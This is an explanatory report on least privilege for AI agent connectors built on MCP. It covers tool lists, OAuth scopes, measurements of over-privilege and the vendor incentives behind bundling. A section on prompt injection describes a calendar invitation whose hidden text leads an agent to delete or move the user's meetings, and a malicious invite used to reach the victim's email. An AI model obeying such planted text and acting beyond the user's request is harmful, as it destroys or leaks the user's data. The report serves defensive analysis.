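# Why connectors give AI agents more power than their tasks need, and how to make narrow access the default

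## What decides what a connected AI agent can do?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions as well as writing text. To reach anything outside its conversation, such as a calendar, a mailbox or a company database, the agent needs a connector, a packaged link to an outside service. Users of Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's ChatGPT pick connectors from a catalogue, much as they pick phone apps.

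A connector usually comes with every operation its vendor chose to build and permissions wide enough for all of them, so someone who wants help looking up a meeting may also give the agent the power to delete one. Under least privilege, an old principle in computer security, a program should have only the authority its task requires. This limits the damage when a program makes a mistake or an attacker takes it over, because a program without the power to delete a calendar can't delete it in either case. Google gives much the same advice to developers who use its calendar service, telling them to "choose the most narrowly focused scope possible".

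No single party decides what an agent can do, so it is hard to tell how far a given agent departs from least privilege. For example, suppose a user keeps their meetings in Google Calendar and asks Claude, "What meetings do I have on Thursday?"

### From the question to the calendar

The host is the application the user types into. It runs the model and manages the links to outside services. Most of those links follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for listing and calling the operations a service offers. At the other end of the link, the connector's vendor runs a program called an MCP server. Google's *MCP Reference* says this server "acts as a proxy" between the service and the model. Google runs an MCP server for Calendar, so it is both the connector's vendor and the service's owner. For many other connectors, the vendor and the owner are different companies.

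Before asking the first question, the user has to connect the host to the MCP server. Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the host first contacts the MCP server without credentials. The server refuses the request and directs the host to an authorization server, the service that can grant access. The host opens a browser window there, and the user signs in to Google and sees a consent screen with the permissions the host is requesting. These named permissions, such as viewing or editing events, are called scopes. If the user agrees, the authorization server issues an access token, a string of characters that carries the agreed scopes and that the host attaches to every later request.

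This procedure is OAuth, an older web standard that lets one application act on a person's account at another service without learning the password. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes the token as authority borrowed from the account owner. The owner consents once, and the agent may then make hundreds of calls that the owner never imagined.

The host next requests the tool list from the server. A tool is one operation, with a name, a description and an input format. Google's server has nine tools, and the host gives the model the list along with the user's question. The model then chooses which tool to use, a design that Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) calls "model-controlled". To look up Thursday's meetings, the model picks `list_events` and fills in the date.

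The host checks its settings for that tool and sends the call, with the token, to the MCP server. The server checks the token and fetches the events through Calendar's API (application programming interface), the operations that Calendar makes available to other programs. Calendar returns only events that this user's account is allowed to access. The server passes them to the host, and the model writes its answer.

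Some connectors work differently. When the vendor and the API's owner are different companies, the MCP server must not forward the host's token to the API. Dissanayaka explains that the server must get its own credential instead. The calendar API then enforces the scopes on that credential. Authorization is also optional in MCP. A server on the user's computer can read a key from the machine's settings, in which case no consent screen is needed.

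### Four limits, set by different parties

The Thursday request could have failed at four points: the tool list, the token's scopes, the account's own rights and the host's settings.

The connector vendor writes the tool list. If Google had not built a tool for deleting events, neither the user nor the host could have added one. Hosts don't claim much influence over the list. Anthropic warns in its directory entry for the connector, *Google Calendar*, that it "does not control which tools developers make available".

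The API's owner defines the scopes, and everyone else must choose from them. Google's *CalendarScopes* lists 17 for Calendar, ranging from viewing the user's own availability to permanently deleting every calendar the user can access. The setup instructions in Google's *Configure the Calendar MCP server* call for four of them. Three are read-only, and the fourth, `calendar.events`, allows viewing and editing events on all the user's calendars. The Thursday question only requires listing events, which Google allows with a read-only scope.

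The customer, meaning the user or the user's employer, controls the account's rights. An agent that acts through someone's account inherits that person's rights. Google defines several roles for each calendar, rising from one that sees only free and busy times to reader, writer and owner. If a colleague gives the user only the reader role on a calendar, the user's agent can't change it. But every user owns their primary calendar and can't give up that role, so account rights don't restrict the agent on the calendar most people ask about. They can restrict the agent more if it has its own account. For a connector that a whole team shares, Anthropic recommends a dedicated Google account, which has no access until someone shares particular calendars with it.

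The host's settings are the last factor. The host provides the controls, and the user or an administrator sets them. In Claude, the owners of an organization's plan can set each tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". According to Anthropic's *Use connectors to extend Claude's capabilities*, these settings can only narrow what the underlying service permits.

The four limits apply together. Write T for the actions the tools make possible, S for those the token's scopes cover, A for those the account may perform and H for those the host lets through. The agent's capabilities C are the actions found in all four sets:

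C = T ∩ S ∩ A ∩ H

If N is the set of actions the task needs, over-privilege is whatever remains of C after taking N away.

Suppose a user grants all four scopes, blocks nothing and asks about their own calendar. The agent can use nine tools but needs only one. Of the other eight, four only read (`get_event`, `list_calendars`, `search_events` and `suggest_time`), and four can change the calendar or answer for the user (`create_event`, `update_event`, `delete_event` and `respond_to_event`). If the user had withheld `calendar.events`, the second four would fail, and the agent's unneeded access would be limited to reading.

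The table shows how each party could remove an unneeded power. Sharing has two rows because inviting a guest to one event and giving someone access to a whole calendar are separate operations. Google's server has no tool for sharing a whole calendar, but a connector from another vendor, Composio, does. Its *How to connect Google Calendar to Claude* lists tools that create and delete a calendar's access rules.

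| Unneeded power | Tool list (connector vendor) | Token scopes (API owner) | Account rights (customer) | Host settings (host) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create an event | Omit `create_event` | Grant read-only scopes | Reader role, on shared calendars only | Block `create_event` |
| Delete an event | Omit `delete_event` | Grant read-only scopes, which also stops creating | Reader role, on shared calendars only | Block `delete_event` |
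| Share an event by inviting a guest | Accept no guest list when creating or updating | Grant read-only scopes | Reader role, on shared calendars only | Block creating and updating altogether |
| Share a whole calendar | Omit the tool, as Google does | Withhold `calendar` and `calendar.acls` | Any role below owner, on shared calendars only | Block the sharing tool |

The token, the vendor and the host can't all set the same limits. None of Google's 17 scopes lets an application create events without also letting it delete them, so the vendor or the host has to provide the limit if a user wants an assistant that books meetings but never cancels them. Guest invitations are harder for the host to limit. Claude's settings apply to a whole tool, and the guest list is only one of the tool's inputs, so using those settings to block invitations also blocks new events.

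Over-privilege also depends on the task. If the user next asks to move the Thursday call to Friday, the agent needs `update_event` but still doesn't need `delete_event`. Even `list_events`, the only tool needed for the original question, gives the agent more access than necessary, because it can return events from days other than Thursday and none of Google's scopes limit access by date.

### Approvals, spare authority and what the user can see

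A capability marked "Needs approval" is hard to count, because the agent keeps it but a person must approve each use. By default, Claude asks before each action it takes through the calendar connector. In its Auto mode, actions can run without asking unless an automated check flags them or the organization requires approval, and Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* acknowledges that the check can miss risky actions. Google's server also sends its own approval requests before sensitive actions, such as changing a shared event. The protection all of this gives depends on whether people read what they approve. Privacy International's *Risks in turning AI chatbots into AI agents... and using MCP* doubts that they do, because cookie banners have already worn people out and the "always allow" box is tempting. It seems safer to count only "Blocked" as removing a capability.

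A token can also hold authority that no tool uses. Cronofy, a scheduling company, explains to customers why Google's consent screen lists permission to permanently delete their calendars. Some of its features, such as creating a calendar, require the full `calendar` scope, which includes deletion. Cronofy has no code that deletes calendars. An agent working through such a connector couldn't delete one either, because it would have no tool for doing so. But a thief could use the token to delete calendars, and so could the agent if an update added the missing tool. Such authority is outside C for now, but enters it as soon as another limit is relaxed.

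Users may struggle to find out what C is. Anthropic's directory lists nine tools for Google Calendar, and its help pages describe creating, updating and deleting events. But an Anthropic setup guide for the same connector describes it as read-only. The guide may be out of date, but a user who relied on it would have the wrong idea of what they were connecting.

### How a meeting invitation can turn into a command

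All of this would matter less if agents acted only on their users' wishes. The main reason they may not is prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page, an email or a calendar event's description. The attack works because a language model follows instructions it finds in text and can't reliably tell the user's from an attacker's, as the protocol's maintainers explain in a blog post (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

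Calendars are an easy target because strangers can often add text to them by sending an invitation. Suppose one of the Thursday events has a description that contains an instruction to clear the rest of the week. `list_events` returns that text along with the real meetings, and the model may treat it as a request and call `delete_event`. The permissions allow the deletion, even though the user never asked for it. If any of the four limits had removed deletion, the call would fail, but the same text could still lead the model to move meetings with `update_event` or decline them with `respond_to_event`. A token with read-only scopes would prevent those changes too.

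Other connectors in the same conversation add to what an agent can do. Privacy International cites a security researcher who used a malicious calendar invitation to reach a victim's emails through the Google Calendar and Gmail connectors. The Model Context Protocol maintainers conclude that risk is a property of the whole session, because users routinely combine tools from several vendors. C is therefore best worked out across every connector that is switched on, even those the task doesn't need, such as Gmail for the Thursday question.

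### Many narrow tools or one broad one

The nine calendar tools form a bundle, a set of capabilities that the user must accept or refuse as a whole. At least they do at the moment of connecting. Afterwards a host with a switch for each tool can take the bundle apart, because each tool does one recognizable thing. (Vendors can also attach labels to their tools, called annotations, that mark them as read-only or destructive, though a host has only the vendor's word for them.)

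Other connectors put a lot of power into a single tool. One example in the Model Context Protocol specification is `execute_sql`, which runs the database query it is given. SQL, the usual language for databases, can look up a record, change it or delete the whole table, and all of these would go through the same tool under the same name. A tool like this is a generic executor, meaning that it runs whatever call or code the model supplies.

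A switch for each tool is of little use here because `execute_sql` runs both harmless and harmful queries, and the switch can only block or allow them all. An approval prompt helps only if it displays the query and the user can read SQL. That leaves the token's scopes and the account's rights. If the account is read-only, the database will reject a deletion however the model phrases it, and the customer can usually set up such an account without the connector vendor's help.

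The number of tools is therefore a poor guide to how much an agent can do. Anthropic (2026) lists 21 tools in the connector for BusyCal, a Mac calendar program, and five in the connector for its rival Fantastical. Both connectors can create, change and delete events. BusyCal's vendor has divided the work more finely, with separate tools for moving an event, duplicating an item or deferring a task, so a host can block more actions individually.

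## How much more are agents given than they need?

It is fairly easy to count what an agent can do, because hosts list their connectors' tools and many vendors publish their code. But outsiders rarely see what people ask their agents to do, so it is harder to measure how much access those tasks need. Most published figures therefore describe how much agents can do and how quickly that is growing. A few studies try to estimate over-privilege, and their estimates range from under 1% of servers to more than 80%, largely because they measure different things.

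### Connectors keep changing after approval

Users and employers approve a connector as it is on a particular day, but the vendor can change the connector's tools and permissions later. This is called connector drift. The most detailed count of it is in *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*, by PromptArmor, a company that sells connector monitoring. PromptArmor followed 2,517 connectors from mid-May to the end of June 2026, and 931 of them (37%) changed in some way.

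Vendors added 1,686 tools to connectors that were already live, and connectors requested 86 new scopes. Twenty-one connectors that could previously only read data gained tools that create, edit or delete it. They make up less than 1% of the total, but this change may matter most to a customer who approved a connector because it was read-only. Vendors also rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions, which can affect when the model uses a tool. According to PromptArmor, users rarely get notice of such changes or a new request for consent.

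The most striking case is Dropbox. An employer that approved its connector at the start of the study was approving eight tools, three of which could write. By the end of June the connector had 24 tools. Ten could write, and four were labeled destructive. PromptArmor also lists a rise from zero scopes to eight, but the zero probably reflects an incomplete listing, since a connector that could already write to Dropbox almost certainly had some permission to do so.

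PromptArmor has a commercial interest in making drift look large. The "every nine minutes" in its title counts a reworded description the same as a new power to delete files. That pace would also produce about 6,700 changes in six weeks, but the changes PromptArmor itemizes add up to about 3,900. Slack, Brex and Dropbox account for 57 of the 86 new scopes, if PromptArmor counted them all the same way.

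The 37% figure may be too low, however. The two directories held only 1,442 connectors in early May, so many of the 2,517 must have joined later and had less time to change. If all 931 changed connectors had been among the original 1,442, the share would be 65%. The true figure for established connectors is probably between 37% and 65%.

PromptArmor doesn't say how many tools vendors removed, so connectors may have grown less than its count of additions suggests. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced the published versions of 515 MCP servers and found that vendors had retired 22.1% of the original tools by the latest version and modified another 32.5%. The average number of tools per server still rose, so vendors added more tools than they removed.

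Kraishan, a researcher who doesn't sell a monitoring service, also found evidence of drift. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined MCP's public registry, where anyone can publish a server. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or web address. In 370 cases the server kept its name but moved to a different address. Most of these moves were probably routine, but a user's software can't distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so Kraishan's figures can't confirm how many tools vendors added.

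### Where ChatGPT's 13,000 new actions came from

In PromptArmor's study, the total number of actions (ChatGPT's name for tools) across ChatGPT's connector directory rose from 7,148 in early May to 20,214 at the end of June. At least 87% of that increase must have come from newly listed connectors, because existing connectors on both hosts together gained only 1,686 tools.

The new connectors seem to have more tools than the older ones. ChatGPT's directory grew from 1,014 connectors to 1,933, and the additions must have averaged about 12 tools each, compared with seven per connector in early May. This fits the idea that vendors now ship bigger bundles of tools, but it doesn't explain why.

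The evidence of a shift towards more dangerous tools is weaker. The number of ChatGPT actions that OpenAI flags as destructive tripled, from 798 to 2,415, but their share of all actions rose only from 11% to 12%. On Claude, the share of tools that can write fell from 28.0% to 27.3%.

A connector can gain tools without becoming over-privileged. The vendor may have split the same work among more tools, as BusyCal's did, or users may need the new ones. For example, an agent has to move and delete files to tidy a Dropbox folder, and the eight-tool version may have been too narrow for that.

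### Counting what tools can do

What tools do is a better starting point than how many there are. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers, covering November 2024 to February 2026. A language model sorted them into three groups: perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. As a check, fourteen people each labelled 100 tools and agreed with the model 81% of the time.

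Stein then estimated use from downloads. By this measure, action tools rose from 27% of use to 65% over the 16 months, though they made up only 36% of published tools. Much of the rise came from a few popular general-purpose servers that let an agent control a browser or a computer. Developers chose to install these, which suggests that demand for broad access explains at least part of the trend.

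The download figures cover only 3,854 servers, mostly for software development, and leave out the hosted connectors that people add to Claude or ChatGPT. They also count each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a developer installs a server with 20 tools to read one kind of file, Stein's method counts all 20 as used, so it can't separate the tools people wanted from those that came with them.

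Two other studies are about over-privilege, but they too measure capability. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, scanned the source code of 2,562 MCP applications for calls to sensitive resources. They found network calls in 1,438 applications, system calls (such as starting another program) in 1,237, file access in 613 and memory access in 25. They conclude that MCP applications frequently have excessive privileges, but they never check whether an application needs the calls it makes, as a weather connector needs network calls.

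Li and colleagues also report that less popular applications make more sensitive calls, with 1,837 in the group that has ten or fewer stars on GitHub, a site where developers share code. But their totals for the different star ranges add up to 2,562, the number of applications studied, so these appear to be counts of applications rather than calls. If so, system calls are more common in popular applications, appearing in 45% of the least popular ones and 91% of those with 1,001 to 10,000 stars. This may be because popular applications do more.

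*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents a scanner that looks for risky keywords in code and tool descriptions. It can also run a server in a sealed test environment and record what it does. The scanner flagged 367 of the 491 attack samples in a benchmark, and the capability it found most often was writing files. On nine deliberately vulnerable servers, the keyword search caught only the two written in Python, while the test environment caught all nine.

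These results show that the scanner can find risky capabilities, but the samples were built to be dangerous, so they don't show how common over-privilege is among ordinary servers. A high risk rating also doesn't mean that a server has more access than it needs. In one of the paper's examples, the scanner rates a server that reads local financial reports as high risk because it can read files, which is the server's only purpose.

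### Three ways to estimate need

PromptArmor, Stein, Li and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues all counted capabilities without estimating need. Researchers who do estimate need use three main methods: comparing the access granted with the access used, comparing code with its declared purpose, and judging what each task needs. The Google Calendar connector, which has nine tools, is a simple example of how much the methods' answers can differ. Suppose that over three months a user's agent uses only the tools for listing, creating and updating events.

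| Method | What counts as needed | Unneeded tools, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Compare grants with use | The tools the agent used in three months | Six |
| Compare code with declared purpose | Anything that helps to manage a calendar | None |
| Judge task by task | The tools for "What meetings do I have on Thursday?" | Eight |

Each of the three answers is correct under its own definition of need. The connector is the same in every row, so the answers differ only because the definitions do. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes the underlying difficulty: permissions wide enough for every task an agent supports will often be too wide for any single one.

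Comparing the permissions granted with those used requires only a list of permissions and a log. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) made this comparison for 2.4 million workers and found that 96% of their application permissions went unused over 90 days. Oso sells permission controls for agents, and the 96% figure includes many people who took no action in the application concerned. Among those who did, 83% of permissions went unused. The data cover people rather than connectors, but they are relevant to agents that act through an employee's account.

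*GenericAgent* (2026) reports some similar evidence on agents. In its tests, four tools accounted for 92% of the calls made by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which has dozens of built-in tools. But rarely used tools can still be necessary. An accountant may need a permission only at the end of the year, and a 90-day log would probably not show it. Use can also overstate need, because an agent may take actions its task didn't require. For connectors, hosts are in the best position to compare the access granted with the access used, since every tool call passes through the host.

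**Code and declared purpose.** *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to compare the descriptions of 19,200 tools with their code and found a mismatch in 9.93%. The most common problem was a description that promised more than the code could do. For example, a tool might claim to search local and cloud files but search only local ones. Such tools have less power than advertised, so the 9.93% isn't a rate of over-privilege.

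This method also depends on the vendor's own description. If the stated purpose is as broad as "manage your files", almost any tool fits it. To try to get around this, Longo, Verna and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Permissions*, grouped 1,069 Microsoft 365 apps by what they do and looked for unusual sets of permissions within each group. Some apps could read and change data across a whole organization without a clear reason, while others seemed to lack permissions they needed. But this comparison can't detect the excess if every app in a group asks for too much.

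Measuring excess access task by task is closest to the definition of least privilege, and it takes the most work. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that teach an agent a procedure. One skill was meant to chart the user's working sessions, but it also sent the report to an outside Telegram account.

Wu and colleagues confirmed that 6,590 of 68,312 skills, or 9.6%, contained over-privileged actions. They first flagged 8,328 skills with actions outside their declared purpose. They then generated sample tasks for each flagged skill and replayed them without the suspicious action. They counted the action as over-privileged if the task still succeeded, or if the user's request had never authorized it.

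The two methods gave different answers for the same skills. Wu and colleagues used the task test only on skills they had already flagged, so it could only lower the count. The gap would probably have been larger if the test had covered every skill. The researchers also judged the actions that skills took rather than the powers they held, so their results would not include an unused `delete_event`, even though an attacker could exploit it.

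### Database servers that ask for too much

The strongest evidence that excess access is widespread comes from *MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which studied 254 public MCP servers that connect agents to SQL databases. It compared the access that each server's setup instructions call for with the operations in its code, much as earlier researchers did for Android apps. It sorted both into three levels: reading, writing and administration. In 207 servers (81.5%), the instructions called for a higher level than the code appeared to use.

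Some gaps were extreme. Forty-seven servers requested full control of the database, though 31 of them only read and inserted records. One recommended a superuser account, which can do anything, to read three tables.

In terms of the four limits, this is mostly authority in the credential that the tools don't use. It differs from the excess tools in the calendar example. A server with a needless deletion tool and a credential that permits deletion would pass the test, because its code and its instructions match. The figure could also be too high for generic executors such as `execute_sql`, because their code may contain no fixed queries and Ma and colleagues' comparison leaves out queries set only when the server runs.

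Developer error or convenience seems a more likely cause of this kind of excess than vendors' incentives. A superuser account adds no feature to a server that only reads data, so the vendor gains little from asking for one, except perhaps setup instructions that work the first time. The customer can often fix the problem by supplying an account with fewer permissions.

In Kraishan's census of the registry, a scanner searched the code of 14,353 servers for signs of over-broad authority, such as wildcard scopes, and flagged 127. Kraishan checked 42 of these findings by hand and judged only ten correct, which lowers the estimate to about 0.2% of servers. Ma and colleagues' rate is several hundred times higher, but the two studies measured different things. A request for a superuser account in the setup instructions might not leave any trace in the code that Kraishan's scanner could detect.

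### When there is no smallest grant

Even a complete description of the task may not determine which permissions the agent should get. A grant is sufficient if it permits every action the task needs. One sufficient grant is smaller than another if it permits only part of what the other permits. But two sufficient grants can each permit something the other doesn't, and then neither is smaller.

Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, built sample tasks from groups of related operations in the tables Microsoft and Google publish, which list what each permission allows. Between 29.8% and 33.3% of the tasks for Microsoft Graph, the API for Microsoft 365 data, had no single smallest grant. For Google the figure was 3.2%, which Xu attributes to narrower scopes for each service. Real requests may differ, since the tasks came from the tables rather than from records of agents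 at work.

Benchmarks can hide this problem. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tests whether agents choose a more powerful tool than they need, and Xu points out that it excludes cases where the difference in privilege was ambiguous. Excluding these cases makes agents easier to score, but customers still face them.

One of Xu's examples is an agent that needs to read basic information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. The `bigquery` scope would permit 286 operations across ten services, including some that change data. The read-only alternative, `cloud-platform.read-only`, would permit 565 operations across 27 services. A customer who worries most about damage should choose the read-only scope, and one who worries most about leaks should probably choose `bigquery`.

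## Why does a vendor gain by shipping everything at once?

A vendor that builds a connector has to decide which tools to include and which permissions to request when a user first connects. One explanation for over-privilege is that vendors gain by including and requesting more than most users need. Extra tools cost little to build and may attract customers. Requesting a permission later may drive some customers away. If unneeded access leads to an accident, the customer suffers most of the damage. These reasons are plausible, but the evidence is uneven, and some of it suggests that vendors are more selective than the explanation implies.

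### Tools are cheap to add, but vendors leave most of them out

Many companies that offer a connector already had an API, and many publish a machine-readable description of it in the OpenAPI format. The description lists the API's operations and their inputs, so a program can turn each operation into a tool without a developer writing any code.

In *From REST to MCP*, Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues (2025) generated tools from the descriptions of 77 APIs and tested 2,190 of the tools. At first, 76% worked. Most failures came from mistakes in the descriptions, such as missing sign-in details. After the researchers' software repaired some of these mistakes, 94% of the tools worked. GitHub's description lists 1,114 operations. The researchers tested 81 GitHub tools, which all failed at first and all worked after the repair.

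A vendor could therefore ship a tool for almost every operation with very little effort, but few do. Mastouri and colleagues also examined 116 official MCP servers from a July 2025 catalogue and compared 42 of them with their vendors' full APIs. The median server covered 19% of the API's operations. For APIs with more than 300 operations the median was 6%, and only five of the 42 servers covered everything. Vendors also seem to have chosen with some care, since they left out 93% of the operations that delete something and 81% of those that only read.

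These figures are evidence against the idea that vendors ship whatever they can. But 19% of a large API can still be far more than one task requires, and customers usually get the vendor's whole selection. Of the 87 servers that ran entirely on the vendor's web API, 64 had no setting for turning on only some of the tools. The 23 with that setting had a median of 35 tools, compared with 16 for the other 64, so vendors may add it only when the list becomes unwieldy. The study also predates the growth that PromptArmor recorded in 2026.

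Removing tools can be easy, so the ease of producing them doesn't explain why a vendor wouldn't offer a smaller set. Mastouri and colleagues' software can drop the kinds of operation that vendors usually omit and merge overlapping ones, which reduced the median number of tools per API by a third.

Databases may be an exception. In *MCP database servers need smaller tool catalogs*, a short post for other developers, Hansen argues that a database server with one broad query tool is the easiest kind to build and also the riskiest. A vendor who wants separate tools for approved queries has to design each one.

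### What a broader connector may win

If a user asks an agent to move a meeting and the connector has no tool for it, the user sees the failure at once and may complain or try a rival. If the connector has a deletion tool that the user never needs, the user notices nothing. A vendor that relies on complaints to decide what to build will therefore hear about missing tools much more often than surplus ones. Models do choose less accurately from long lists of tools, but a user can't easily trace a poor answer to the surplus.

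Breadth might also help a connector get noticed. According to Anthropic's guidance for developers, Claude can recommend a connector from its directory during a conversation if it seems relevant to the user's task. A connector that can do more is relevant to more tasks, so it might be recommended more often. This is only an inference, though, since Anthropic makes every listed connector eligible for recommendation regardless of its size.

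OpenAI, by contrast, describes the strongest apps as "tightly scoped" and requires developers to request only the information their apps need (*Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, 2025). But it also says that it may feature popular apps more prominently, which could reward breadth if broader apps attract more users. It isn't clear whether scope or popularity matters more for placement in practice.

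There is better evidence that a vendor loses free promotion for its more powerful tools when it splits a connector. Anthropic lets a vendor list a version with safe defaults and give enterprise customers a separate address for one with more permissions. Claude treats the second version as a custom connector and so never recommends it.

### Asking now or asking later

A later request for more access interrupts people who are already using the connector and may make them wonder why the vendor wants it. Some may never respond. The host can also make a later request riskier for the vendor. Chrome, for example, disables an extension whose update needs a more serious permission warning until the user accepts it.

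No figures are available on how many users connectors lose this way, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 10,000 people are about to install a connector, and each is worth $20 to the vendor. The connector needs read access from the start, and the vendor is deciding when to request write access.

If the vendor asks for write access now, 0.5% of users refuse and leave, which is 50 people, or $1,000. If the vendor waits, each user has a 30% chance of needing write access later, and 20% of the users it asks then will leave. The expected loss is 600 people, or $12,000, so the vendor gains $11,000 by asking now.

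Suppose also that each user who grants write access faces $2 of expected harm, perhaps because an attacker might trick the agent into deleting files. The table adds a case where a later request drives away only 1% of the users who receive it.

| Vendor's choice | Users lost | Cost to the vendor | Users who grant write access | Expected harm to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask now | 50 | $1,000 | 9,950 | $19,900 |
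| Wait, and 20% of those asked leave | 600 | $12,000 | 2,400 | $4,800 |
| Wait, and 1% of those asked leave | 30 | $600 | 2,970 | $5,940 |

In the 20% case, asking now costs users $15,100 more in expected harm than waiting does. Most of that harm falls on users who get nothing in return, because about 6,965 of the 9,950 who grant write access will never need it. The vendor has little reason to count this harm unless it has to pay for it, and it would have to pay for about 73% of the harm before waiting became its better choice.

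In reality the vendor's share probably isn't zero, since an accident can damage its reputation and a large customer may negotiate compensation. But the deleted files belong to the customer, who also does most of the work of recovering them.

But waiting drives away 550 more users, who lose whatever the connector was worth to them. If it was worth more than about $7.45 to each of them, asking now would be better for the vendor and users combined.

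The vendor's choice depends on three quantities. Let a be the share of users who leave if the vendor asks now, p the chance that a user will need the permission later, and b the share of users who leave when asked later. The vendor loses fewer users by asking now if:

a < p × b

With a at 0.5% and b at 20%, this holds whenever p is above 2.5%, so the vendor would ask everyone for any permission that more than one user in 40 might need. At a 30% chance of need, the two choices lose the same number of users when b is about 1.7%. If b is only 1%, waiting loses fewer users, 30 instead of 50. A host could therefore change the vendor's decision without penalties by making later requests quick and easy to understand.

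For some connectors, a may be close to zero. Of the 87 servers that Mastouri and colleagues examined in detail, 42 used an API key and only nine used OAuth. Users who paste in a key usually see no list of permissions that might put them off.

### Bundling and the cost of unwanted parts

A vendor can earn more by selling products together than by selling them separately. Adams and Yellen (1976), in *Commodity Bundling and the Burden of Monopoly*, analyzed a monopolist that can sell two goods separately, together or both ways. Suppose one customer would pay $8 for a set of reading tools and $2 for a set of writing tools, while another would pay $2 for the reading tools and $8 for the writing tools. If the vendor sells the sets separately, its best price is $8 each, so it sells one of each and earns $16. If it sells them only as a pair for $10, both customers buy and it earns $20.

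The vendor gains because the two customers place different values on each set but the same value on the pair. Schmalensee (1981) describes this in *Commodity Bundling* as reducing the diversity of buyers. In Schmalensee's model, selling only the bundle apparently always leaves buyers worse off than separate sales would.

*Bundling Information Goods* (Bakos and Brynjolfsson, 1999) extended the theory to very large bundles. People's values for one item can vary widely, but their average value per item in a large collection varies much less, because high and low values offset each other. Suppose that customers' values for each tool are spread evenly between $0 and $1, and that a customer's value for one tool is unrelated to their value for another. A vendor that sells a tool alone does best by charging 50 cents, which half of the customers pay, so it earns an average of 25 cents per customer.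 In a very large bundle, almost every customer's average value is close to 50 cents per tool. The vendor can charge slightly less than that, sell to nearly everyone and earn almost twice as much per tool.

This result assumes that copies cost the seller almost nothing, which is roughly true of software tools. It also assumes free disposal, meaning that adding an item can't make the bundle worth less to a buyer. A cable subscriber, for instance, loses nothing by ignoring a channel. Free disposal fails for a connector's tools, because an attacker may be able to make the agent use a deletion tool that the user has ignored. If a tool is worth v to a user and having it causes expected harm of h, its net value is v − h, which is negative for a user with no use for the tool because v is zero. Bakos and Brynjolfsson acknowledge that the benefits of bundling may disappear if some buyers place a negative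 value on some items, such as advertisements.

Their results also indicate how much harm would make a bundle less profitable than separate sales. With values spread evenly up to $1, a very large bundle earns less than separate sales once each item costs the seller more than about 41 cents to supply. If buyers notice the expected harm and deduct it from what they are willing to pay, it reduces the vendor's profit just as a supply cost would, so the same threshold of about 41 cents per tool applies. If buyers don't notice the harm, they will pay as though the unused tools were safe, so the bundle stays profitable and the users bear the risk.

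The theory fits connectors only loosely for other reasons too. Many connectors have no separate price and come with a subscription to the underlying service. In *Not Ready for Prime Time?*, a survey of the field, Kobayashi (2005) concludes that most papers on bundling are theoretical, rest on restrictive assumptions about monopoly and ignore common reasons why firms bundle.

Bakos and Brynjolfsson find that when groups of customers want systematically different things, a seller can earn more from a menu of bundles than from a single bundle. If many customers only look things up, a vendor might earn more by offering a read-only connector alongside the full one.

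### What economists found in mobile apps

Mobile apps provide better evidence of how vendors behave, because Google's Android app store listed the permissions each app requested. Kummer and Schulte (2016), in *When Private Information Settles the Bill*, collected data on about 300,000 apps in 2012 and again in 2014. They counted permissions that could reveal private information, such as a user's location or contacts. Free apps requested an average of 1.14 of these permissions, and paid apps requested 0.37.

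Free and paid apps may do different things, so Kummer and Schulte also compared free and paid versions of an app from the same developer. They checked by hand that the paid version had no extra functions in each of 496 pairs. The two versions requested the same number of privacy-sensitive permissions in 304 pairs. The free version requested more in 191 pairs, and the paid version requested more in one.

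This is good evidence that incentives can cause over-privilege. The paid version shows that the app could work without the extra permissions. The developer probably requested them in the free version for money, since many free versions carried advertising, and access to personal data can make advertising more valuable or give the developer something to sell. Developer error and coarse permission options are unlikely explanations, because the same developer had the same options for both versions.

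Kummer and Schulte also estimated how much demand apps lose by asking for more access. Apps with privacy-sensitive permissions that were unusual for their category had roughly a fifth fewer installations than similar apps. When the researchers followed apps that changed their permissions over several months, the estimate was much smaller. Installations of these apps grew about two percentage points less per month when they had a sensitive permission, against average growth of about 15%. For the 496 pairs, the estimated loss was about 10%, but the sample was too small to distinguish this from no effect. The version published in *Management Science*, Kummer and Schulte (2019), also found lower demand for apps with sensitive permissions after accounting for price and functions.

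Apps linked to widely used websites, such as those of Facebook and Starbucks, suffered no penalty. If connectors are similar, an established company might lose almost no users by asking for everything at the start. In the worked example, *a* would then be zero, and the vendor would ask for any permission that might be useful.

A second line of research examines whether companies request more user data when they face less competition. Kesler, Kummer and Schulte (2020), in *Competition and Privacy in Online Markets*, followed about 1.5 million Android apps every quarter from October 2015 to January 2018. They used Google's lists of similar apps to identify competing apps. *Apps in Less Competitive Markets Collect More User Data*, a summary from the German research institute ZEW, reports that one or two apps dominated almost a third of the identified markets.

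Apps with larger market shares, and apps in more concentrated markets, requested more privacy-sensitive permissions. To test whether competition was the cause, Kesler and colleagues studied Google's creation of eight new app categories, announced in July 2016, which made rival apps easier to find. Competition increased in the affected markets, and the apps that Google moved then requested fewer sensitive permissions. The link between market power and permissions appeared only among free apps, which again suggests that developers wanted the data to make money.

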